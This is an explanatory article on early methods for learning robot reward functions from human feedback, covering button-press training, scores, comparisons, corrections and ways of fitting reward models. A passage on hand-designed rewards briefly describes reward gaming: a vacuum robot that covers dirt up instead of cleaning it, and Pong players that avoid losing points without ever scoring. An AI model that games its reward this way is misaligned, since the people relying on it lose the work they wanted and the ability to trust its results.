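# Learning reward functions from human preferences in robotics and control: the early methods and how much feedback they need

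## What it means to learn a reward from human judgements

Reward learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training robots, and other machines that act step by step, on tasks for which nobody has a good formula for success. A person watches what the machine does and judges it, for instance by picking the better of two attempts. A program then fits a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or action, to those judgements, and the robot trains itself to maximize the total of those numbers. Researchers in robotics and control worked out the main methods between about 2008 and 2021. Throughout that period, the practical question was how many human judgements and how much practice a robot needs before it behaves well.

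### Reinforcement learning with one leg

The training is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A standard test case is the hopper, a simulated two-dimensional figure with one leg. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, part of the manual for a library of such tasks, describes a torso, thigh, leg and foot joined by three hinges.

Eleven numbers describe the hopper's *state* at any moment: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three joints, and six velocities. An *action* is a set of three torques, one for each joint. The program chooses an action every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, or 125 times a second, using a rule called the *policy*. One run of the policy produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions. A run lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds.

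The library comes with a hand-designed reward, meaning one that an engineer wrote as a formula. With the default settings, each step earns

reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

where the 1 is a bonus for not having fallen over. A hopper that stands still earns about 1 per step, and one that moves at two metres per second earns about 3. The total over a trajectory is the *return*: roughly 1,000 for standing through a full run and 3,000 for moving through it. The general definition, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it, lets later rewards count for less:

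R(τ) = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here τ is the trajectory, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. If γ is 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. The return can vary between runs because the hopper starts each run from a slightly random position and the policy may be partly random, so the learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest *expected* return.

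### Easy to recognise, hard to write down

Forward hopping is easy to reward with a formula because the simulator already outputs the hopper's speed. Anyone can tell a good backflip from a failed one in a second or two, but it is hard to say which of the eleven numbers should be large, and when. The default settings also make a backflip impossible, because they end the run as soon as the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

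Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray did write a backflip reward, and they printed it in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). In words:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

Joint power is torque times joint speed, added up over the three hinges. The formula has no term for leaving the ground, turning over once or landing on the foot. It rewards spinning backwards at each instant, and gives more reward when the hopper is high up and its joint power is high. The result is a flip, presumably because a one-legged figure has no other way to keep spinning. The idea of a backflip doesn't determine the weights 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 either. The people who wrote the formula spent two hours on it and found its flip "a lot less elegant" than the one a robot learned from a person's choices between pairs of clips (one- or two-second pieces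 of a trajectory).

Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trace the difficulty of designing a reward by hand to four problems. First, a reward given only for finished backflips would be accurate but almost useless, because an untrained hopper would flail without ever receiving it. The designer therefore adds rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping, and has to balance them against the goal. Second, a robot can collect the reward without doing the job. A vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up. Third, when a task has several aims, somebody must decide how much weight each gets, as the 0.001 in the hopper's formula does for speed and effort. Fourth, some outcomes have no sensible finite value. In a simulated cancer-treatment task, the designer would like to make the patient's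 death infinitely bad, but infinite values break the standard algorithms, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite number.

A person who compares two behaviours doesn't set numerical weights for different goals, but their answers still depend on how they trade those goals off. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) hired contractors to compare clips of the hopper moving forward. The instructions were already a small reward function written in English, telling the contractors to look first at how far the robot's centre moved to the right and to use its height as the tiebreaker.

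### The common loop

Most of the methods run the same cycle:

1. The robot acts. Its current policy, which at the outset may be random, produces some trajectories.
2. A person judges. The program puts a query to the person, such as which of two clips is better, and stores the answer, or label.
3. The program fits a reward model, a reward function estimated from the labels. For comparisons, it adjusts the model until the behaviour that the person preferred tends to get the higher total.
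4. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the reward model's numbers as if they were the true reward. Then the robot acts again.

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) has the robot act, asks a person for a judgement and fits the reward function strictly one after another. Christiano and colleagues run all three stages at the same time, so the robot can keep acting while the person decides.

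A reward model is useful because people are too slow to score every decision an agent makes. An hour of hopper experience contains 450,000 decisions. A model fitted to a few hundred human answers can score them all, including behaviour that nobody has looked at. Some methods don't use a reward model. Wirth and colleagues describe one that ranks whole policies directly from people's comparisons. Its weakness is that earlier comparisons can't be used to judge new policies, so people have to compare every new pair.

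The cycle is repeated because a better policy reaches states that the early one never did, and the reward model's predictions are unreliable there. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the labels at the start for the video game Pong, some of the resulting players learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and they kept up the same rally without end.

### Judging instead of demonstrating

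Demonstration is the more obvious way to teach a robot without a formula. In behavioural cloning, a program records what a demonstrator did in each state and learns to predict the action. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give the example of a small drone that learned to follow forest trails from pictures taken by cameras on a hiker, each paired with the direction in which the hiker walked. The weakness of behavioural cloning is drift, in which small errors carry the robot into situations that the demonstrator never met, where it makes bigger errors.

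Inverse reinforcement learning also fits a reward function, but it infers the reward from a demonstrator's actions instead of from judgements. It looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than the alternatives, trains a policy on that reward, compares the result with the demonstration and adjusts the reward function. Wirth and colleagues point out that a demonstration can be read as a preference for the expert's trajectory over every other trajectory, so fitting techniques carry over between inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning.

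The larger difference is that inverse reinforcement learning needs an expert who can do the task, while learning from preferences needs only someone who can judge attempts at it. Nobody can perform a backflip by setting three torques 125 times a second. Akrour and colleagues had a harder case in mind, the robot swarm. The goal is for the swarm as a whole, so an expert cannot write a reward for a single robot or show it what to do, but can still watch two attempts and say which went better. Zhang and colleagues compare such a person to a sports coach, who helps athletes without being able to match them.

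Learning from judgements also allows a robot to do better than an expert's demonstrations. An expert who only demonstrates never evaluates what the robot tries for itself, and Wirth and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning cannot improve on the demonstrations. Kaufmann and colleagues say more cautiously that it "struggles" to do so, and add that people often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a machine.

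A drawback of comparisons is that each one gives only a single bit of information, whereas a demonstration gives a whole sequence of good actions. Each comparison may well take little effort, though. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, argued that evaluating a performance takes less thought than giving one, but they offered this as intuition and didn't measure it. Where somebody can give a good demonstration, it still makes little sense to throw it away, and Wirth and colleagues suggest using demonstrations for a first estimate of the reward and preferences to refine it.

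### Two budgets under one name

Papers tend to describe how much feedback these methods need in terms of "sample efficiency", which can refer to either the number of human judgements or the number of robot runs. OpenAI meant human judgements when it credited the backflip experiment, which used about 900 of them, with "promising sample efficiency". In the same year, Wirth and colleagues complained that most methods lacked sample efficiency, but they proposed ways to use fewer robot runs.

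*Feedback efficiency* describes how few human labels a method needs to reach a given performance, while *environment sample efficiency* describes how few steps of robot or simulator experience it needs. The backflip took less than an hour of a person's time but about 70 hours of simulated experience. That works well when the simulator runs much faster than real time. A physical robot would need 70 actual hours and would wear out along the way, which Knox and Stone give as one reason to want shorter training.

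A method can use less human feedback by running the robot more, or the reverse. Some methods that Wirth and colleagues survey fully train the policy on the current reward model before asking a person the next query. They need few labels but waste many of the robot's runs, because an early reward model is poor and the robot practises the wrong behaviour. Knox and Stone did the opposite with Tetris, using more human feedback to reduce the number of games needed. A person watched the program play and signalled approval or disapproval of its moves, and by its third game it cleared about 66 lines. Four programs that learned without a trainer were slower, taking between 120 and 5,000 games to reach their best, but three of them ended far higher, at between 3,183 and 586,103 lines.

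The method in *PEBBLE* (2021) needs both fewer labels and fewer steps. It rescores all of the robot's stored experience every time the reward model changes, so old runs stay useful for training.

The number of labels is also an imperfect measure of human effort. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but used less than ten times as much human time, because their raters watched short clips, while Akrour's experts watched whole trajectories.

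### The field from 2008

People were rewarding programs by hand before 2008. Knox and Stone mention robot dogs that learned tricks through clicker training, and Cobot, a software agent in an online community, which used members' rewards directly as its reinforcement learning signal. Knox and Stone added a model of the trainer's numeric reward. Their program acted on the model's predictions, so it could continue after the trainer had left.

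Two groups independently introduced learning from comparisons in 2011. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, tested it on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng et al., 2011) presented a method that learns to rank the actions available to the robot in a given state. Akrour's group spent the next three years reducing the number of questions put to people, and in 2012 reported that a couple of dozen rankings were enough on two small simulated problems.

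Between 2014 and 2018, robotics researchers turned to active reward learning, in which the program chooses each query by estimating how much the answer would help. Daniel and colleagues (2014) used numeric ratings as feedback in a method they called active reward learning, while Sadigh and colleagues (2017) and Wilde and colleagues (2018) learned reward functions from people's preferences. Wirth and colleagues describe a physical robot arm that Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) taught to hand a bottle to someone sitting, walking or running.

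Most of this work relied on features, measured properties of behaviour such as speed or distance to an obstacle, which an engineer had to choose beforehand. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues replaced these features with deep neural networks and moved on to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari games. Their method needed several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task, while leading methods at the time solved the usual toy problems with between 5 and 40, by Wirth and colleagues' count. The 2025 journal version of Kaufmann and colleagues' survey still covers control and robotics more fully than any other area, calling it the place "where many fundamental techniques originate". Researchers later applied the same loop to language models, as in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, which trained a reward model on people's judgements of short summaries.

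## Choosing what to ask people for

A person can give a robot feedback by pressing a button while it moves, scoring a finished attempt out of five, picking the better of two clips, or taking hold of the arm and moving it. These kinds of feedback carry different amounts of information, and people distort each in a different way. The distortions turned out to matter at least as much as the amount of information.

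### Pressing a button while the robot moves

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, set out TAMER, the method from the Tetris experiment, in full. It works as follows:

1. The trainer watches and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program ignores silence, because a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention.
2. The program estimates which action the press was about, and spreads the credit over the last few moments.
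3. It fits a model Ĥ(s, a), the reward it expects from the trainer for action a in state s. Each press shifts the model a little towards the trainer's actual response.
4. In every state, the robot takes the action with the highest Ĥ.

The second step matters when actions come faster than people can react. In Mountain Car, a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to escape, and it takes a new action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a press referred to some moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. An action that lasted from 0.35 to 0.2 seconds before the press fills 0.15 of those 0.4 seconds, so it gets 37.5 per cent of the credit.

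In the fourth step, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot looks only for the action that should please the trainer now, without adding up future rewards. Knox and Stone argued that a trainer who disapproves of a move has already thought about where it leads. The robot also doesn't need to try random actions, since disapproval lowers an action's score until another action scores highest.

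Live feedback takes little skill. Nineteen people trained the car, and the four without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better. On average, their cars beat a well-tuned reinforcement learning program for the first five attempts, and then the program caught up. For Tetris, Knox and Stone told trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. Most had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the program play any better.

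In 2013 Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, moved TAMER to a physical robot on wheels called Nexi. The robot's state had only two features, the distance and the angle to an object that the trainer could carry around. It had four actions: turn left, turn right, go forward and stay still. Knox, who was the only trainer, taught it five behaviours with a hand-held remote:

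| Behaviour | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the object | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Stop at conversational distance | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Turn away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Turn from side to side unless the object is close in front | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Move as if the object repels it from behind | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Knox probably took longest to teach the first behaviour because he had half a day's more experience and a better training strategy by the time he taught the other four.

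Most of the failed sessions failed because the robot's information didn't match what the trainer saw. The motion-capture cameras sometimes lost the object, so the robot kept reacting to the object's last known position while Knox judged the robot by the real one. The researchers fixed this with an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and the last four behaviours then succeeded in consecutive sessions. The robot also took time to visibly perform an action after choosing it, so the researchers made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds. Knox and colleagues point out that another drawback of TAMER considering only immediate reward is that the trainer has to teach the right move in every situation and can't just reward the robot for reaching the goal.

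The alternative is to treat the button presses as a true reward and have the program maximise their total over time. *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) did this for a simulated artificial arm. A myoelectric prosthesis moves in response to electrical signals from the wearer's muscles, and someone has to work out which signals should produce which movement. The researchers recorded signals from four muscle groups of one able-bodied person as they reached, relaxed and retracted an arm. A trainer then watched the simulated arm with the target position drawn over it, and pressed keys worth +0.5 or −0.5.

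The program updated itself after every 5 milliseconds of recorded signal, far faster than anyone can press keys, so each press gave a reward that faded quickly over the following steps. Without this, the program didn't settle on an accurate policy. After 300,000 steps and less than 10 minutes of the trainer's time, the elbow and wrist stayed on target for most of the test, which used signals recorded on a different day. The researchers also trained the arm with a fixed rule that gave +1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians of the target and −0.5 otherwise. That also worked, over 750,000 steps, but such a rule needs the target angles in advance, and a wearer who wants to zip up a new backpack doesn't have them.

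Pilarski and colleagues warned that inconsistent rewards from a trainer could undo a good policy. Their program explores more when rewards stop matching its predictions, so a trainer who loses interest or changes standards can make a steady arm jittery again.

### Praise for improvement

People change their standards during training. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers expect more as the robot improves, but they didn't test it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats).

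The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the last of three rounds, every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. The dogs differed only in the first two rounds, when their behaviour was bad, mediocre or perfect. People rewarded improvement. For the identical first step of the last round, they gave an average score of +9.8 to dogs that had been bad, −18.3 to dogs that had been mediocre and −10.8 to dogs that had been good. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 25, but the scores for the formerly bad dogs differed clearly from those for both other groups.

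MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows its current policy from state s onward. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. While the robot always picks the worst, the middle action has an advantage of +1 and deserves praise. Once the robot always picks the best, the middle action has an advantage of −1 and deserves blame. By then the best action's advantage has fallen to zero, which fits the common observation that trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

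Their algorithm, COACH, plugs the trainer's feedback f straight into the policy:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, ∇π is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability, and α is a step size. Praise makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. COACH doesn't fit a reward model, so there is no learned reward that could score new behaviour or train a second robot.

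A test on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, showed how COACH differs from TAMER. The trainer used a burst of rapid reward presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot trained with TAMER saw both together, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward. TAMER had scored the single press lower than the earlier burst, which brought the score for staying still below the score for driving, whereas under COACH any praise strengthens the action.

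One of the researchers then taught the TurtleBot five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, including the time to check that it worked. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer had to build up from parts. These times are impressive, but the trainer was an expert in the method, and the robot used image features designed by hand around the ball and the cylinder.

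COACH also depends on the trainer behaving as the theory assumes. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally with three plausible kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback, which it was designed for. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

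A more modest approach is to accept that some presses are mistakes. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe a method called Advise, which treats each press as a vote on whether an action was right. If trainers vote correctly with probability C, and an action has Δ more "right" votes than "wrong" ones, then the robot gives that action the weight

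C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, a lead of two votes gives a 94 per cent probability that the majority is right. Counting votes handles random mistakes well, but not a standard that rises steadily, because the votes are then wrong in the same direction.

### Marks for a whole attempt

A trainer can instead score each attempt after the robot finishes. This removes the problem of timing, and in principle a score gives more information than a comparison. A five-point score carries up to 2.3 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two attempts. Ten scores also put ten attempts in order, apart from ties, while comparing every pair would take 45 questions. Daniel and colleagues' robot learned to grasp from such scores.

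The advantage disappears if a 4 doesn't always mean the same thing. A trainer who gives 4 to the first attempt that stays upright may give 3 to a much better one an hour later, and a program that takes both numbers literally will learn to prefer the worse attempt. The virtual dog experiment measured this kind of shift in marks for single steps. Marks for whole attempts probably shift in the same way, since the trainer still has to choose a standard and remember it.

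A study of a robot arm at a supermarket checkout gives some evidence that people's scores are noisy. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) had five people train the robot and then score the results from 1 to 5, both their own and one another's. The two sets of scores differed by 0.6 points on average, which the researchers attributed to small differences in taste. But two of the five gave other people's results higher average scores than their own, the opposite of what differences in taste should produce. With only five people this may be chance, but it's a reason not to base a reward function on half-point differences.

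### Choosing between single actions

Comparisons take away much of the problem of shifting standards. If a trainer judges two actions a and b in the same state, the difference between their advantages is

A(s, a) − A(s, b) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

V(s), the standard set by the robot's current behaviour, cancels out when a trainer compares actions in the same state, so a strict trainer and a lenient one should pick the same action. Their choice may still change as the robot improves, because the value of an action depends on what the robot does next.

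*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz et al., 2012) developed the action-ranking approach that Cheng et al. had introduced a year earlier. Each answer identifies the better of two actions in a particular state. The learner can turn these answers almost directly into a policy, since the robot only has to take the top-ranked action.

To compare two actions, a person has to foresee their consequences. A strong chess player can do this for two moves, but nobody can say which of two sets of joint torques a hopper should apply for the next 0.008 seconds. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead had a program try each action from a given state, follow the current policy to the end and compare the outcomes. Their experiments ran in simulation with no human judgments, so the results don't measure how well people would do. The method also has to return to exactly the same state before trying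 each action, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a physical robot.

### Comparing clips and whole runs

Zhang and colleagues argue for comparing stretches of behaviour when a robot has many joints and an unfamiliar body, because a person who is already looking at outcomes may as well compare the behaviour itself. The two stretches also don't have to start from the same state.

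A person comparing two stretches of behaviour reports only which was better overall, not which moment made it better. For the hopper, a pair of one- to two-second clips contains 250 to 500 actions, and a pair of full runs contains up to 2,000. Each answer gives a single bit of information about all of those actions, so the program needs many answers to work out which ones made the behaviour better.

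Short clips narrow this down and take less time to watch, but they can have two problems that whole runs avoid. A clip may leave out the part that matters, for example by ending just before the robot falls. Two clips may also show different stages of a job, such as picking up a plate and putting down a cup, which makes it hard to say which is better.

A person can also rank several attempts at once. Four attempts have 24 possible orders, so a full ranking provides up to 4.6 bits of information and answers six pairwise comparisons. The person watches four attempts, whereas six separate comparisons would mean watching twelve. But they have to keep all four in mind, and a mistake about one attempt can affect three of the six comparisons.

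A comparison gives the robot information only about the behaviour the person was shown. If every attempt shown is bad, the person can only say which is least bad.

### Showing the robot something slightly better

A correction adds the missing alternative. In the checkout study, a two-armed robot called Baxter had to move groceries without, for instance, swinging a knife past a customer or carrying something heavy over the eggs. Jain and colleagues used *coactive learning*, in which the user only has to improve a little on what the robot proposes. The robot plans several paths, ranks them by its current estimate of the user's preferences and shows them in a simulator. The user can then do one of two things:

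- *Re-rank.* The user clicks on the first path in the list that is better than the top one.
- *Move the arm.* Baxter's arm goes light when someone holds its wrist, and the user guides it to a better position at one point along the path.

Re-ranking is a comparison in which the user searches for the better option. Users can move the arm when re-ranking can't help, such as when the paths near the top of the ranking are all bad but already in the right order.

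The robot scores a path y in a situation x as w · φ(x, y), a weighted sum of features. Engineers chose the features, which include how far the object tilts, how contorted the arm is, and how close an object with one property (say, sharp) comes to an object with another (say, fragile). After the user replaces path y with a better path ȳ, the program updates the weights:

new w = old w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

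If the robot's path takes a knife within 5 centimetres of a flower and the user's version keeps it 20 centimetres away, the weight on that distance rises by 15. Weights on features that have the same value in both paths stay the same.

The user's path doesn't have to be the best one, or close to it. Jain and colleagues proved a limit on the average *regret*, the gap between the path the robot proposed and the one the user would have liked best:

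average regret ≤ a constant × (1 / (α√T) + total shortfall / (αT))

T is the number of rounds, and α is the fraction of the gap that a correction is expected to close. The shortfall measures how far corrections fall below that. If the corrections are reliable, four times as many of them halve the limit. Corrections that close half as much of the gap double the limit, and the robot still learns, but more slowly.

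An expert rated 1,300 paths across 16 checkout tasks, and the researchers checked how well each program's ranking matched the ratings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect top three, coactive learning averaged 0.83 over 20 rounds of feedback. A planner with hand-coded preferences scored 0.57, and one that only avoided collisions scored 0.39. The hand-coded planner did well at keeping fragile things safe (0.77) but badly when there were people near a sharp object (0.31). Some rules, such as keeping a vase upright, were easy to write, but others were hard.

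Another program received the same corrections but treated each corrected path as ideal, as a method for learning from demonstrations would, and scored 0.46. A user may improve the same path twice, which would be impossible if the first improvement were already ideal, so a correction only makes sense as a statement that one path is better than another.

The five users then trained the physical robot on ten tasks. On average, each task took about three re-rankings, two arm movements and 5.5 minutes. Individual users' average times ranged from 4.6 to 7.8 minutes. Users relied more on moving the arm as the tasks got harder. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) extended the system to 35 household tasks with another robot, the PR2. Its arms don't become light enough to move by hand in the same way, so users dragged points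 of the path on a screen.

Bajcsy and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, removed the separate training session. When a person pushes a robot arm because it has come too close to something, their program treats the push as information about what the person wants, whereas conventional controllers treat it as a disturbance and return to the original path. The program bends the rest of the planned path in the direction of the push, compares the features of the bent path with those of the original, and changes the weights much as Jain's does. The robot then replans while it is still moving. In a user study with a robot arm doing household tasks, people spent less effort and time pushing than they did with a controller that gave way to the push but didn't learn from it.

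Pushes are quick and natural but imprecise. A person who shoves a cup away from a laptop may tilt it too, and the update then changes the weight on tilt as well as on distance. Corrections in general need someone who knows what motion would be better and can produce it, at least at one point along the path. A person can do this for an arm moving at a moderate speed but would not be able to for a hopper in the middle of a backflip.

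### Adding words to a comparison

People often know why they prefer one attempt over another, but a plain comparison doesn't record the reason. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a robot that serves toast. In one video it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses a spatula but drops the toast. People will disagree about which is better, and the same person may choose differently on another day.

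In one method, annotators watch two whole runs and compare them separately on qualities named in words, such as speed, hygiene or smoothness. The researchers fixed the list of qualities for some tasks, but annotators wrote their own for the toast task. The reward model, a pretrained vision-language model, takes the video and the name of a quality and returns a score. The policy learns from runs labelled with all their scores, so an operator can later ask for high speed and high hygiene together.

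The researchers compared it with the same type of policy trained on a single "which is better overall?" judgement. They ran each policy 20 times per task on a physical arm:

| Task | Separate qualities | One overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 94% | 77% |
| Plate toast | 70% | 10% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% |

The policies in the right-hand column had about as many labels as those in the left, except for the shorts, where matching the number would have cost too much. The bowl task isn't quite a fair comparison, because it tests whether an operator can redirect the robot after training, which a single overall score doesn't allow. Without that task, the averages are 73 and 39 per cent, which is still a large gain. Better answers may not account for all of it, because one policy also learns from several scores and the other from only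 one. In a simulated task of putting two objects away in the right order, the gain was only from 79 to 84 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

Torne and colleagues report that each label took about 1.85 times less time to collect, because an annotator watches two videos once and answers several questions. But the toast task had 1,477 labels for 295 pairs of videos, or about five per pair, so at that rate each pair would take about 2.7 times as long as a single overall judgement.

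Named qualities also make shifting standards less harmful. As the robot got better at folding shorts, the annotators went from labeling whether each fold happened at all to labeling wrinkles and final alignment. Because these new concerns had their own names, the old labels kept their meaning, which would have changed if the annotators had been giving a single overall score.

The evidence for simply attaching reasons to an overall choice is weaker. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road vehicle driving to a goal, each with one or more tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They trained the reward model to predict both the choice and the tags, and added its output to a hand-designed reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. They also tried regularisation,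 which penalises learned rewards that are very large or change sharply from moment to moment, and requires no input from the annotator.

| What the reward model learned from | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 78.3% | 73.3% |

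Reasons helped when there was no regularisation. Three people who compared the resulting routes without knowing which policy had produced them also preferred those routes more often, with the preference rate rising from 33 to 65 per cent at the lower weight. But regularisation alone raised it to 68 per cent. With regularisation in place, adding reasons improved the success rate at one weight and reduced it at the other, although the vehicle kept further from obstacles at both. Nayak and colleagues call regularisation a "strong alternative", and since it needs no extra feedback from people, it would make sense to try it before asking them to give reasons.

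### What each kind of answer requires

The training times in these studies come from different robots and tasks, and in two cases the researchers trained their own systems, so the times don't show which kind of feedback is fastest. It is easier to compare what each kind requires of the person giving it.

| Kind of feedback | Skill needed | Information per answer | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
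| Live button press | Recognise good and bad moves as they happen | Approval or disapproval of roughly the last second | Standards rise as the robot improves; credit goes to the wrong action |
| Mark for a whole attempt | Judge the result and keep to one scale | A position on the scale, up to 2.3 bits for five points | The same mark means different things at different times |
| Choice between two actions | Foresee what each action leads to | Which action is better in one state | People can't judge fast, low-level actions |
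| Choice between two clips or runs | Recognise the better behaviour | At most one bit, spread over hundreds of actions | Attempts that are good in different ways, or clips from different stages |
| Ranking of several attempts | The same, with all of them in mind | Up to 4.6 bits for four attempts | One misjudged attempt affects several comparisons |
| Correction or push | Know a better path and be able to show part of it | A better path, and how it differs from the robot's | Unintended changes count as wishes; impractical for fast movements |
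| Choice on several named qualities | Recognise and name what matters | One choice per quality, about five per pair for the toast task | More time per pair; someone has to set the balance between qualities |

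## Turning comparisons into a reward function

A comparison records which of two behaviours a person preferred, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number for every state or action. To infer these numbers from comparisons, a researcher has to assume what form the reward function takes and how a person's choices depend on it. The second assumption has to account for mistakes, because people sometimes pick the worse behaviour.

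### A weighted sum of features

Most early methods used the same linear form as the supermarket robot. The *utility* of a trajectory τ, meaning its value to the person as a whole, is

U(τ) = w · φ(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + …

Here φ(τ) lists the trajectory's features and w their weights. If the features of a trajectory are totals over its states, the same weights also give a reward for each state, w · φ(s). *APRIL* shows that these rewards add up to w · φ(τ), the value for the whole trajectory. So a person can judge whole runs, and the robot can still receive a reward at every step.

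A linear reward has few numbers to learn, but it can't represent some ordinary preferences. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that plays mini-golf with eight targets of different value. Each shot is described by its speed and angle. A reward that is linear in the angle always rises or always falls as the robot turns left, so a target in the middle can never have the highest reward. An engineer could fix this by adding the distance to each target as a feature. Bıyık and colleagues instead replaced the linear reward with a Gaussian process, which can fit a curve and estimate how uncertain it is at each point.

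### Fitting the weights with a margin

*APRIL* finds the weights with a *ranking support vector machine*, or ranking SVM. It solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to w · φ(better run in pair i) − w · φ(worse run in pair i) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Each constraint requires the preferred run to score at least one point more than the other. The slack ξᵢ is the number of points by which a pair falls short. If it is between 0 and 1, the two runs are in the right order but too close together, and if it is above 1, they are in the wrong order. C sets how strongly the objective penalizes slack. The term ½‖w‖² keeps the weights small, since otherwise the program could reach any margin by scaling up all the weights.

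Suppose a robot divides its time between driving freely, touching a wall and standing still:

| | Driving freely | Touching a wall | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Run 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Run 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

Suppose a person prefers run 1 to run 2. If C is large, the smallest weights that put run 1 a full point ahead are 0 for driving, −2.5 for touching the wall and +2.5 for standing still. The person probably disliked the collisions, but a liking for standing still would explain the answer equally well, so the method gives the two features weights of equal size. If the person then prefers run 3 to run 1, the weights become +5 for driving, −5 for touching the wall and 0 for standing still.

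The ranking SVM handles contradictory answers with penalized slack variables, but it does not model how likely a mistake is. It also returns a single set of weights, without indicating how many other sets would fit the answers about as well.

### Four assumptions about mistakes

The alternative is to model the person's answers as partly random. Let d be the utility of behaviour A minus the utility of behaviour B. Each model turns d into a probability that the person picks A.

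The *probit* model, which Bıyık and colleagues use, assumes that the person perceives the value of each trajectory with a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and picks whichever seems better:

P(A) = Φ(d / (√2 σ))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is less than x.

The *Bradley-Terry* or *logistic* model is the one that Christiano and colleagues fit to short clips. It takes the utility of a clip to be the sum of the predicted rewards at its steps:

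P(A) = e^(total of A) / (e^(total of A) + e^(total of B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other. The sum has no discount factor, so the model assumes that people don't care when in the clip something good happens.

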